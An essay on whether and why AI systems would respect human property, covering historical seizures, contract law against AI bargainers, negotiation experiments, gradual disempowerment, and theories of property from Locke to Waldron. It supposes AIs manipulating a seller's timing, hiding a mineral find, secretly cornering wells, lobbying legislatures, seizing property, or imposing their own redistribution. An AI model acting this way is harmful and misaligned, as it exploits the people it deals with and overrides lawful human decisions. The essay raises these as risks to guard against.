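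In "Unbundling Institutions" (2005), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson found that protection against seizure had a large effect on long-run income and investment, while contract enforcement mainly affected the form that finance took. Their explanation is that people can often work around bad contract law, for example by dealing with those they trust, but can't easily work around a government that robs them. Other economists have criticised the data on settler deaths used in the study.

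The result fits Assadi's claim that insecure property is expensive. But the United States and Australia are among the former colonies that count as safe for investors, and both took almost all their land from the people who lived there. The statistics measure how secure property is for people the legal system protects, so a country can score well even after robbing others.

Foreign investors are a middle case, because they have contracts and courts but no votes. Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin studied governments' seizures of oil companies from 1960 to 2006 and found that seizures were more likely when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. Seizing an oilfield deters later investors, but a high enough oil price can make it worthwhile.

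### How much would carry over to AIs?

People own nearly everything and run the courts, and the AIs would be the newcomers, so people would start from a much better position than the Cherokee or the Tasmanians did. The closer parallels are groups that once held power and then stopped being useful. Russia's landlords lost their estates within months of the 1917 revolution. India's princes lost their states after independence, and in 1971 parliament abolished the pensions that the constitution had guaranteed them, but many kept palaces and private fortunes. Unlike the Bolsheviks, India's government had millions of other property owners to reassure.

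These cases give little support to Assadi's hope that slow contact will protect people. The United States expelled the Cherokee after half a century of making treaties with them, and war broke out in Tasmania twenty years after settlers arrived. In both places the pressure grew when the newcomers found a profitable new use for the land, such as cotton or sheep. For AIs, that use might be power stations and data centres. A slow start would help people only if AIs came to depend on the same property system as people during that time.

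The cochineal makers were protected because Spaniards needed them and couldn't copy what they knew. This protection is the least likely to last with AIs, which learn largely by copying what people know.

Other owners' fear of being next is more likely to protect a weaker group's property, but it depends on the details of the law. In 1823 the Supreme Court had held that Indian nations had only a right to occupy their land, which was a weaker title than a settler's. Georgia could therefore cancel Cherokee titles without casting doubt on anyone else's. By contrast, any of India's princes could have his state annexed for lack of an heir. If AIs and people held the same kinds of shares and deeds in the same registers, an AI that saw a court cancel people's entries would have more reason to worry about its own.

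## Could people lose out badly without any law being broken?

People can also lose out badly without any court cancelling their legal title. Suppose AIs follow the constraint perfectly and never steal, defraud anyone or break a contract. A Texas rancher could still sell her land to an AI for far too little. She could keep the land but find that her savings no longer pay for food and power. Or she might live comfortably while a few families came to own nearly everything else. The legislature could also change the law to her disadvantage after AIs lawfully lobbied it.

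### Contracts between unequal minds

A court can undo a contract that one side obtained by fraud. But fraud generally requires a false or misleading statement, on the assumption that people who know the truth can look after themselves. An AI that knew the rancher well might get her to sell without misleading her about any fact, by making its offer on the day she was most likely to accept. If it had worked out that there was lithium under the ranch, it could usually keep quiet, because a buyer dealing with a stranger generally has no duty to reveal what the land is worth.

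The legal doctrine of undue influence covers unfair persuasion even when nobody lies. It protects people who are under the persuader's control, or who have good reason to trust the persuader to look after them. In *Russo v. Miller*, an American case summarised by LexPlug, a woman with a history of psychiatric illness sold her land at a grossly inadequate price. The people who talked her into it were secretly working for the buyers, and she had no independent advice. The court ruled that she could cancel the sale.

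Courts presume undue influence in some relationships. As CAUL OER Collective's *Undue influence* explains, the stronger party then has to prove that the weaker one acted voluntarily and understood the deal well. The rancher has no such relationship with a stranger's AI, though she might have one with an assistant she consults every day. The test also assumes that a person can understand the deal if someone explains it properly. If no human could understand it, a strict court would have to cancel it, along with many other complicated deals between people and AIs. A lenient court might accept a signed statement that she understood the deal, but that wouldn't protect anyone.

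Desperation alone isn't enough to cancel a sale. In 1938 Paul and Alice Leffmann, German Jews who had fled to Italy, sold a Picasso for $12,000 after commission to pay for their escape. A relative later sued the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York to get it back. In 2018 the court took the family's account as true and still dismissed the claim (the judgment is reprinted in Open Casebook's *Defenses Against Contractual Liability*). Under New York law, duress generally has to come from the other party to the contract, and the pressure on the Leffmanns came from governments, not from the art dealers. An appeals court upheld the dismissal because the claim came too late. A person who sold her land to an AI because she couldn't otherwise afford to eat would face the same difficulty over duress.

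The most promising protection is unconscionability, which lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract. American courts look at both how the parties reached the deal and its terms. *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) describes a "sliding scale" on which more unfairness in one can make up for less in the other. But the judge must notice that the terms are unfair. If the rancher lost her land through the combined effect of forty harmless-looking clauses, a human judge might miss it for the same reason she did. And courts in some legal systems consider only whether the person decided freely, not whether the terms are fair, according to *Undue Influence*, an entry in Max-EuP, an encyclopedia of European private law.

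Stone (2025), in *A Democratic Conception of Consumer Contracts*, observes that contract law encourages people to picture "two roughly equally situated parties" working out a deal. Ordinary consumer contracts are already far from that, because the seller's lawyers write the terms and the customer can only accept or refuse them. Competition and consumer law limit the damage. They could do the same for standard contracts with AIs, but they would help less with a one-off negotiation over a ranch.

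Courts also have trouble judging knowledge when software makes the trade. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, caused the trading firm B2C2's software to sell at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the contracts. As Cheong and Zou explain, the majority asked what the programmer had known, and found no evidence that he had foreseen the other traders' mistake or set out to exploit it. A dissenting judge thought any reasonable trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. The majority limited its approach to software that does exactly what its programmer wrote. If an AI devises its own strategy, there may be no programmer who knew anything relevant.

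### When AIs bargain for people

The rancher could have her own AI bargain for her. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how well this works with 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent with $100 to spend then haggled for them without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, in the version of the market whose deals the employees actually carried out.

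The company also ran three versions just for the study. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The mean price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost people roughly 12% or 13% of a typical deal. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

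The employees didn't seem to notice. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

These were small sums between colleagues, but losses at this rate would add up. If someone moved all her savings to a new investment once a year and lost 12% each time, she would have 0.88^10, or about 28%, left after ten years, before counting any returns. She could avoid most of that loss by buying funds at public prices, without haggling.

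Weaker agents also do worse in simulations with larger sums. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real products, including cars and houses. Compared with a strong model bargaining against itself, weak buyers facing strong sellers paid 1% to 2% more, and weak sellers facing strong buyers took in 7% to 14% less. Some buyers revealed their budgets when asked and then accepted prices above the list price. One small model went over its user's budget in about 12% of cases.

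Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AIs over supply contracts. The weakest models accepted money-losing contracts 19.2% of the time, and the stronger ones at most 0.6% of the time. An automatic profitability check would catch these contracts, but it would miss a profitable one that was much worse than it should have been.

However, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that current AI agents could tell what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this to get a better deal. The opening offers largely determined the result. This is some comfort for now, but developers have strong commercial reasons to fix this weakness.

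AIs can also help both sides at once. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had 344 people negotiate the sale of a web domain in pairs. In half of the experiment, an AI then interviewed each side in confidence and suggested a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted, as they did 87% of the time. Once the price was settled, a buyer could, for example, safely admit to needing the domain quickly, and the seller might be glad to close quickly too.

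The suggestions rarely changed the price, which limits what such an AI could do for the rancher. If she had already agreed to sell for a tenth of what her land was worth, the buyer would veto any revision that corrected the price. She needs help before she signs, from an adviser with a fiduciary duty (a legal duty to put her interests first). Yang and Nyarko describe a dispute over whether AI services can have such duties. Critics say a company can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Defenders reply that fiduciary law often deals with people who serve more than one party.

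The law could require people to consult an adviser of this kind before any large sale. It could also bar people from signing away some things, as American law already does with future Social Security payments. Together these rules are probably the best answer to unequal bargaining. But the adviser has to be nearly as capable as the AI on the other side, and the experience of Anthropic's employees suggests that people can't tell when it isn't.

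### When necessities cost more than savings earn

People can run out of money without ever signing a bad contract. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, note that about 60% of American national income goes to labour. Most people can buy things because they can work. If AI takes over the work, wages may rise for a while and then collapse. AIs might also outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing expensive even as entertainment becomes almost free. Businesses might stop making some things people need because customers could no longer pay enough.

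For example, suppose a retired couple have $1,000,000 that yields 5%, or $50,000 a year. Their necessities cost $20,000 a year now, and the price rises by 10% annually. After *n* rises they cost $20,000 × 1.1^*n*, which is about $47,200 after nine rises and $51,900 after ten, more than the couple's income. Even if they reinvest what they don't spend in the early years, they run out of money in the 26th year, although nobody has taken any of their property.

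The couple's savings last forever only if their yearly return, *r*, is greater than the yearly rise in prices, *g*, and they start with at least *C*/(*r* − *g*), where *C* is the first year's bill. With prices rising 10% a year and a first bill of $22,000, their $1 million must earn at least 12.2% a year.

Returns that high are plausible if AI makes the economy grow very quickly. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5% once machines can do all the work. But not everyone would earn such returns. They report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that 42% of Americans own no shares and about a quarter have no wealth. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing, and old houses can't be used to make robots.

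Necessities may not become scarce for a long time, either. A bidding war for land and energy should raise the share of world income that goes to owners of natural resources, but Trammell and Patel estimate that share at about 5% and see few signs of an increase. They expect it to rise eventually if solar panels and robot factories fill the planet.

Even 5% of a rich enough economy could support everyone. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so 5% of it, shared equally, would give each person about $730. In an economy a hundred times as large, the same share would be about $73,000 each, enough to live well unless the price of necessities had risen nearly as fast as output. Governments could guard against that by linking payments to the price of food and power and funding them with a tax on land and energy, which would bring in more money as those prices rose. Getting countries to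 share the money with one another would be harder.

### Who would own the machines?

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. When hammers become more plentiful relative to the workers who use them, each hammer becomes less valuable and each worker more valuable. So when the rich accumulated capital, they drove down their own returns and pushed up everyone else's wages.

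Robots that could do all the work would end this correction. A new robot wouldn't need a worker to operate it, so robots would stay useful as they multiplied, and nearly all income would go to their owners. Capital is already distributed much less equally than income. Trammell and Patel put the United States' Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and estimate well over 0.9 for shares.

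If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a very high level. Small differences in either would keep it growing. Suppose two families earn 10% a year on their wealth, and one reinvests nine-tenths of its income while the other reinvests half. Their fortunes grow by 9% and 5% a year, so the ratio between them doubles about every 19 years. Rich investors can also buy into private companies that are closed to small savers. Poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up, which is to combine imported machines with cheap labour.

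Trammell and Patel therefore propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially high taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. They accept that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, because growth would then come mainly from saving.

The tax would also have to be international. An investor with equal amounts in two countries could respond to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, the investor would need about a decade to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the other, but at 100% only a year. A tax haven might then outgrow the rest of the world and become too powerful to punish.

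In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) questions both the argument's prediction that labour's share of income will fall to zero and its claim that a global capital tax is essentially the only remedy. Trammell and Patel have since conceded part of the second point, accepting that a tax on consumption could also equalise what people have to spend, though it would leave ownership of the machines concentrated.

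Concentrated ownership might not be a disaster if everyone else were rich too. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander considers a future in which everyone gets a basic income of $50,000 and investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invested half of that income would have $25 million a year later. He admits that this is science fiction, but it shows how little a person might need to start with. He also thinks it quite likely that voters would tax the very rich once the economy no longer depended on them. Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should become easier in one respect, because there would be no hard work left to reward.

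Jan Kulveit, who led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected in the comments on Trammell and Patel's essay that AIs would end up with the capital. He argued that technology would keep creating new kinds of assets, AIs would understand them better than people did, and the human share would fall to roughly zero. This could happen if AIs can own property, as Assadi and Barnett propose. If AIs can't, people will still own everything on paper, and the danger is that they will no longer understand or control what is done in their name.

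### Changing the law by lawful means

Welfare and taxes protect people only if governments keep them in place. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because governments need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AIs staffed the police, every government would be in a similar position. Elections could continue, but governments could ignore voters with fewer consequences.

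This could happen without anyone planning it. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and governments would feel the same pressure from rival states. Wealth from AI would pay for lobbying, which could produce laws that made AI even more profitable. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. AIs could do the same work much more cheaply, for example by drafting a different argument for each legislator. They could do this without the vote, and if they had it, a developer could win elections by running more copies of them.

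Relying on the state to share out the wealth may make this worse. People who live on government payments have less influence over the government than people whose taxes support it, and the government has more influence over them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people would depend on politics instead of the market.

The titles reading would stop AIs from lobbying to weaken the rancher's rights. But it might also forbid them to help collect a new tax on the largest fortunes, one of the main remedies for concentrated wealth.

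Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive without human labour. People can have power because others need them or because they could do a lot of damage, and AI may spread the ability to do damage more widely. Kulveit replied that engineered diseases threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A government that feared its citizens' weapons would also have a reason to want fewer citizens. Kulveit's argument is stronger, because a weapon that would mostly kill other citizens is a poor way to protect their rights.

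A better reason for hope is that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. But the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to run it, so its example covers only part of the problem. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. People might interrupt that progress if they noticed in time that they were losing influence.

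Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major decisions AIs make, limiting AI influence, and strengthening human control over important institutions, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. AIs that refused unlawful orders, as O'Keefe and colleagues want, would make it harder for a government to cancel an election, but wouldn't stop anyone from legally winning one with better lobbyists. Limits on AI lobbying and constitutional guarantees of a basic income would have to come from legislatures, and people have the best chance of getting them while governments still need their work and taxes.

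## Were present holdings justly acquired in the first place?

If nobody changes the rules, a few families could lawfully come to own almost everything. They could defend their fortunes by saying that they had only built on what they already owned, but that defence fails unless those original holdings were rightfully theirs.

The Texas rancher paid for her land, but the seller must have owned it, and so must whoever sold it to him. G. A. Cohen observed in *Nozick on Appropriation* (1985) that every such chain begins with someone taking private ownership of a thing that had no private owner. The same is true of the metal in the rancher's pump, which somebody once dug out of the ground. A sale can only transfer an existing title. Philosophers have offered several accounts of how titles could begin, and each gives an AI a different reason to respect the titles people hold now.

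### Locke's acorns

John Locke assumed in his *Second Treatise* (1689) that God gave the earth to everyone in common, but that each person owns their own body and labour. Someone who gathers acorns under an oak comes to own them by mixing labour with them. Locke argues that if gathering the acorns didn't make them the gatherer's, then boiling, eating or digesting them couldn't have done so either. He applies the same reasoning to land, and concludes that a person owns as much as they can till, plant and use the product of.

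Locke thought the gatherer didn't have to ask the other commoners, because anyone who waited for all mankind to consent would starve. But hungry people only need permission to eat. *Between Starvation and Spoilage* (2024) explains that earlier writers had distinguished using a thing from owning it. Samuel Pufendorf, for example, imagined a society in which acorns belonged to whoever gathered them, though nobody owned the oak.

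Locke held that people may take only what they can use before it spoils, and must leave "enough, and as good" for others. A man who drinks from a river injures nobody, because the others still have a whole river. The spoilage limit matters much less once people use money, because gold doesn't rot, and neither do modern shares. A farmer may therefore own far more land than he can eat from if he sells the surplus for gold. Locke argued that by agreeing to use money, people had tacitly agreed to unequal possessions.

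Locke believed there was still enough land for everyone, since a man without any could plant in "some in-land, vacant places of America". Paul Forrester, in *Locke and George on Original Acquisition*, replies that Native Americans lived in those places, that settlers in Carolina mostly had to pay for land, and that a farm an ocean away from its customers wasn't as good as one in England. Locke should have known about the payments, because he worked as secretary to Carolina's proprietors.

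It is also unclear why mixing labour with a thing should make it yours. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asked whether pouring his can of tomato juice into the sea would make him its owner or just waste the juice. He also asked why a worker should get the whole object rather than just the value the work added.

AI weakens another of Locke's assumptions, that early owners could do little harm because no man's labour could "subdue, or appropriate all". Locke also counted turf cut by his servant as his own property. If an AI's work belongs to its owner in the same way, someone with many machines can appropriate far more than one person could by their own labour.

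An AI that respected property titles for Locke's reasons would have to ask whether the first owner of each piece of land had worked it and left enough for everyone else. It could avoid that question by relying on Locke's claim that, under governments, the laws settle who owns what. A Texas rancher's title would then rest on Texas law, and Locke's example of a man who comes to own acorns by gathering them would do little to support it.

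### A chain of just steps

Nozick's own theory has three parts. People may acquire unowned things by a just process, and may transfer them by sale or gift. A principle of rectification deals with past injustices such as theft and fraud. If the world had always been just, people would be entitled only to what came to them through just acquisitions and transfers.

Nozick compared just transfers to valid steps in logic, which always lead from true premises to true conclusions. His best-known example, from the chapter *Distributive Justice*, starts with whatever distribution of wealth the reader thinks fairest. A million people each pay 25 cents extra to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season with $250,000. Nozick argues that if the starting point was just and everyone paid willingly, the result is just too. By the same reasoning, a family could justly become trillionaires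 by investing in AI, as long as they had a right to the money they invested.

The comparison with logic also shows how fragile the theory is, because one false premise can ruin a proof. Suppose that a ranch has changed hands 40 times, and that each transfer had a 99% chance of being free of force and fraud. The chance that all of them were is 0.99^40, or about 67%, without counting how the first owner got the land. Showing that a clean chain could have existed doesn't justify the holding, just as a thief has no right to money merely because his victims could have given it to him.

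Cohen's *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality* (1986) notes that nobody can recover most of the history Nozick's theory requires. Cohen doesn't think this refutes the theory, since justice may just be hard to detect. But it is still a serious problem for a constraint on AI. A very capable AI could search deeds, letters and court records more thoroughly than any historian, and it would keep finding flaws in property titles. If it respected those titles because of Nozick's theory, it would have less reason to respect them the more it learned.

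Nozick also kept a version of Locke's proviso, the condition that whoever takes something must leave enough for others. He saw that a strict version would rule out all ownership. If there are 100 plots and 101 people, whoever takes the last plot wrongs the person left with nothing to take. Taking the 99th plot was then wrong too, because it left no plot that the next person could rightfully take, and the same reasoning runs back to the first plot. Nozick therefore required only that an owner not leave others worse off by ending their free use of the thing. Losing the chance to own it doesn't count as a complaint. Owners may also make up for a loss with compensation.

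Nozick thought private property usually satisfies the Lockean proviso because it makes economies more productive, lets people try new ideas without a committee's permission, and gives unpopular people more than one possible employer. But he held that someone who owns the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if he became the only owner because everyone else's hole dried up. In Nozick's view, every title carries a "historical shadow" of the proviso, which limits what later owners may do.

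Suppose an AI bought every well in a dry Texas county and charged more for water than people could pay, all without breaking the law. Nozick, the philosopher best known for defending strong property rights, would say that the buyer's rights to the wells no longer held. An AI that follows the law might still have to respect them. Nozick believed that free markets wouldn't lead to such cases, because prices rise as a buyer collects more of a scarce thing. But he noted that a buyer could secretly bid to all the owners at once, so that each would sell believing the others still had plenty. A group of AI agents could do this easily, though it would be difficult for a person.

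The proviso could also apply if AI made human work worthless. As Cohen reads him, Nozick would say that workers without property earn more in wages than they could get by living off unowned land, and that people who can't find any work would have died even if land had never been privately owned. That might have been true when nearly everyone able to live off the land could also find a job. But healthy people with neither land nor wages would be worse off than foragers, and by Nozick's test the owners would owe them compensation, though only enough to match a forager's living.

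*The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* describes a disagreement about how to judge whether an owner has left people worse off. One reading compares their situation with a world without any ownership. Sipriano, whose well ran dry, probably has no complaint on that reading, since Texas is much richer with property than it would be without it. A stricter reading compares their situation with a world that lacks only that particular piece of property, and Sipriano would probably have done better if Ozarka had never owned its wells.

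### The options Nozick left out

Cohen objected that Nozick compared private ownership with only one alternative. His example has two people, A and B, who live off the same open land. Cohen used letters for the harvests, but the argument is easier to follow with numbers, in bushels of wheat:

| Arrangement | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the land freely | 10 | 10 |
| A takes the land and hires B | 15 | 11 |
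| B takes the land first and organises the work equally well | 11 | 15 |
| B takes the land first and organises the work better | 16 | 18 |
| A and B own the land jointly and split the gain | 13 | 13 |

A fences off so much land that B can't live on what is left, and then hires B for 11 bushels. A is a good organiser, so the total harvest rises from 20 to 26. B has one bushel more than before, which satisfies Nozick's proviso.

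But if B is equally good at organising, A gets the larger share only because A took the land first. B may have held back out of consideration for A, and Cohen asks why A should profit from being more ruthless. If B is the better organiser, both would have eaten more if B had taken the land, yet A is still allowed to keep B out. A doesn't need to contribute anything, since B could design the whole division of labour and A could pay B the same 11 bushels and keep 15.

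Nozick also has to assume that nobody owned the land at first. If A and B had owned it jointly, B could have refused to let A fence it and bargained for perhaps 13 bushels. Cohen complains that Nozick neither argues for this assumption nor seems to notice that he needs it. Counting bushels also leaves out that B now has to take orders.

Cohen accepts that under joint ownership people don't really own themselves, because they need everyone's permission to use any part of the world and can hardly do anything without using it. He also concedes that a suitably strict proviso would condemn almost every economic system, including socialism, since somebody would always have done better under another one. So his example shows that being no worse off than a forager is a poor reason to accept someone's title, but it doesn't show which system people should accept.

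If AIs' interests ever count morally, people will be in A's position, because they divided up the earth before AIs arrived. An AI might then ask why it should accept "first come, first served". Telling the AI that it is no worse off than it would be in a world without property would be a weak answer. People who own nothing could ask the same question of those who own a great deal.

### Equal shares and the value of land

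Left-libertarians agree with Nozick that people own themselves but think that everyone has an equal claim to natural resources. The philosopher Hillel Steiner would let people take land and minerals if they paid the value of what they took into a fund that everyone shared equally. The rancher could then keep her barns and fences but would owe the rest of humanity for the bare land. Michael Otsuka argues that the shares should give people an equal chance of a good life, so someone with a serious disability would get more. Dividing resources equally also requires deciding who counts. If AIs counted, a developer could claim a million extra shares by running a million copies of one model.

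The American writer Henry George reached a related conclusion in 1879 by thinking about rent. Forrester, who defends him, starts from Locke's premise that people own their labour. It follows that they own the value their labour adds to a piece of land, but not the value the land would have had without it.

Economists measure the value of bare land by comparing it with the best land that is still free. In Forrester's example, a worker can produce 10 units a year on good land and 6 on poor land. If all the good land has owners but some poor land is free, an owner of good land can charge the worker up to 4 units, because the worker still keeps the 6 units that free land would yield. At an interest rate of 5%, a rent of 4 units a year is worth 4/0.05, or 80 units, so the land has a price even if its owner has done nothing to it.

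While some good land is still free, nobody will pay to use someone else's, so the rent is zero. Rent therefore appears exactly when takers no longer leave "enough, and as good", as Locke's condition requires. Forrester concludes that the community should collect the full rent through a tax on land values. He also argues that if taxing people's earnings is on a par with forced labour, as Nozick said, then so is making a worker hand over 4 units in 10 to someone who did nothing to make the land good.

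George's tax would leave the rancher's deed in force, and she could still live on the land, fence it and sell it. But if data centres made East Texas land ten times as valuable, the public would get the gain. An AI that reads the constraint as protecting the property system could help collect the tax once a legislature had passed it.

Forrester claims that the value of natural resources does not depend on what their owners do. This is plausible for a city plot but less so for minerals, which somebody has to find. Cohen quotes the economist Frank Knight, who listed exploration and development among the costs of taking opportunities into private ownership, "besides the cost of buying off or killing or driving off previous claimants". If a tax took the whole value of the lithium under the ranch, nobody would have a reason to look for it.

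The sums at stake may also be modest for now. Nozick cited an estimate that rent from land and raw materials made up at most 5% of American income, close to Trammell and Patel's figure for the world. If that share grew, it would matter more who has a right to it.

### Can one person's taking bind everyone else?

Some philosophers think that nobody can create a property right alone. When the first owner fences a field, everyone else seems to acquire a duty to keep out without being asked. If people are moral equals, it is hard to see how one person could impose a duty on all the others.

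Bas van der Vossen, in *Imposing Duties and Original Appropriation* (2015), defends Locke against this objection. He argues that taking an unowned thing changes the facts to which an existing duty applies, rather than creating a new duty. Someone who sits down on a park bench makes it wrong for others to sit in that spot, but only because everyone already had a duty not to sit on people.

*Does Initial Appropriation Create New Obligations?* argues that the reply fails because appropriation changes what others must do in the same distinctive way that creating an obligation does. The bench example also makes van der Vossen's case look easier than it is, because nearly everyone accepts a duty not to sit on people, but Cohen's B would deny that there was ever a general duty to respect whatever A fenced off first.

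Van der Vossen (2009) argues in *What counts as original appropriation?* that first possession only settles which things belong to which person, and that the justification for ownership comes from elsewhere. For example, if people may own farms because they need somewhere secure to live and work, then settling on a particular farm explains why someone owns that farm rather than the one next door.

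On this view, an AI could respect the rancher's title without investigating 40 old sales, but it would have to ask whether her ownership meets the general conditions that justify property. Those conditions could be strict. *A Minimalist Theory of Appropriation* (2022) argues that any natural right to take unowned things derives from people's right to preserve themselves and covers much less than most people assume. Such a right might protect the rancher's house and well, but it would do little for someone who owned half the county.

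### Hume's rowers

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that property didn't need a natural title. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he compared the convention of property to two men rowing a boat, who fall into a common rhythm without promising each other anything. People leave one another's goods alone because each sees that the others do the same and that everyone gains from it. Assadi's modern idea of property as a focal point is related to this view.

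Hume thought the rules about who owns what are partly arbitrary. He retold an ancient story about two groups of Greek colonists who heard of an abandoned city and sent messengers racing to claim it. The slower runner threw his spear, and it stuck in the gate before his rival arrived. Hume thought reason couldn't settle which group owned the city. People need some rule, and first possession is obvious and usually easy to apply.

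Hume thought long possession could also create a title, because after enough time nobody can be sure how a holding began. Modern law often allows this too. In Texas, someone who openly occupies and uses another person's land for ten years can usually become its owner if the other person doesn't sue. An AI that respected titles for Hume's reasons could therefore ignore the flaws it found in old deeds, unless correcting them would make the system work better.

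However, Hume's theory applies only when both sides benefit. In 1751 he imagined rational creatures living among people but so weak that they could never resist or make anyone regret mistreating them. He thought that people should treat them gently, but that they would have no claim to justice and couldn't own property. If AIs became strong enough, people would be in the same position as those creatures. They would lose their claim to their property when they lost the power to protect it. If AIs then seized it, people could use Hume's theory to call the seizure cruel, but not unjust.

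The same difficulty arises between people. Karl Widerquist, in *The Problem of Property*, argues that a right has to be reciprocal, and that people without property get nothing in return for respecting it except a promise that others would respect theirs "if you had any". He would pay everyone a basic income from the property that others control. Hume could answer that even the poor are better off than they would be if anyone could grab anything. That may be true, but the comparison is only with chaos, much as Nozick's was only with open land. Cohen's B could accept that some property rules are better than none and still ask for different ones.

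### Kant's provisional property

Immanuel Kant agreed that one person's will can't bind everyone else, but he thought people could use the world before they had reached an agreement. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argued that the first person to take a piece of land has a provisional right to it, which becomes conclusive only under a system of public law with courts that apply to everyone. People who can't avoid affecting each other therefore have a duty to set up such a system, and an owner can't demand that others respect his claim while refusing to submit to its courts.

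Kant gives a better reason than Locke or Nozick for telling an AI not to take property, even from undeserving owners. If a benevolent AI worked out a fairer distribution, as Lermen expects one might, and imposed it, it would be forcing its own decision on everyone else, as Cohen's A did. Its good intentions wouldn't give it the authority to do so. Kant's reason also favours the system reading, because the public law that makes titles conclusive can also change them. Kant thought the state could tax the rich to support people who couldn't support themselves.

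Kant's argument depends on the law expressing the united will of the people who live under it. If AI lobbyists wrote the laws and citizens only obeyed them, titles would again rest on the will of one side, whoever controlled the lobbyists. Kant also held that all property remains provisional until a lawful order covers the whole human race. By that standard, the rancher's deed may be conclusive against her neighbours in Texas but is still provisional against a company in Shanghai or the AI that works for it.

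## What follows where property was stolen long ago?

Kant explains why an AI shouldn't redistribute land on its own authority, but he is less helpful when a ranch's first Texan owner drove someone else off it. Nozick's theory is clear that one theft in the chain of ownership invalidates even an innocent buyer's title. Settlers took much of the land in the Americas, Australia and New Zealand by force or fraud, so the theory counts against much of the property that owners there might use it to defend.

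Nozick's remedy was rectification, which means returning what was unjustly taken or compensating for it. This would require estimating what people would own if the injustice had never happened, then moving holdings towards that. He admitted he knew of no thorough account of how to do this, and he left open how far back to go.

*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* suggests a rule of thumb for societies that lack good records: they could roughly repair past injustices by making their worst-off group as well off as possible. This assumes that victims of injustice generally end up worse off than they would have been, and that the worst-off group is the most likely to descend from victims of the worst injustices. John Rawls, Nozick's main opponent, had defended a similar principle on quite different grounds.

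Nozick thought this rule might well be implausible. But he accepted that nobody could use his theory to condemn a society's welfare payments until someone worked out what rectification required there, unless past injustice clearly couldn't justify the payments. He thought introducing "socialism as the punishment for our sins" would go too far, though past wrongs might make a larger state necessary in the short run.

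Nozick's rule is crude because it would help a poor family whose ancestors nobody robbed, and do nothing for a robbed family that had since done well. He offered it only because historical information was lacking, and a capable AI could supply much of it.

### Guessing at the world without the theft

Even perfect records can't show what would have happened without the theft. In "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992), Waldron asks what would have become of a piece of Maori land if nobody had wrongly taken it in 1865. The tribe might have kept it, or sold it at a fair price to an honest settler who then lost it at poker. Nobody got to make these free choices, and Waldron doubts that a prediction can stand in for them. If an AI correctly predicts that the rancher would agree to sell, she still hasn't sold, so better forecasts wouldn't fully solve the problem.

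The philosopher A. John Simmons replied in 1995 that some of these guesses are safe. The way Native American tribes had lived and chosen before suggests that they wouldn't have parted with land they needed to survive as a people unless someone had tricked or forced them. Doubts about other cases needn't favour whoever holds the land now. If a thief's heirs say that the victim might have gambled the farm away, it is fair to answer that nobody knows because of the theft.

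### The waterholes

Waldron's best-known argument would apply even if people knew the history perfectly. Waldron (2004), in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, restates it with an example about groups who live on a dry plain. Each group has an adequate waterhole of its own, so each may fairly exclude the others. Out of greed, group F unjustly forces group G to share its waterhole, while F keeps its own to itself. Then every waterhole nearby dries up except G's. G would now have to let F's members in even if they had stayed at home until then, so they may remain, although they arrived by violence. Waldron calls this supersession, meaning that a holding that was unjust at first can become just because circumstances changed.

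In a harder version of the example, F could once have walked from its old home to another waterhole in the west, but the invasion has left F too far from it. Waldron thinks G must still share, at least until F can move, because F's infant children did nothing wrong and many of them would die on the journey.

Waldron developed the idea for New Zealand, where the population is about twenty times what it was in 1840 and most people, Maori included, live in cities. His ancestors settled there, and he is sure that this has influenced his views. He accepts that the victims' descendants can demand apologies and may be due at least symbolic compensation, but he opposes handing back the old titles as though nothing had changed.

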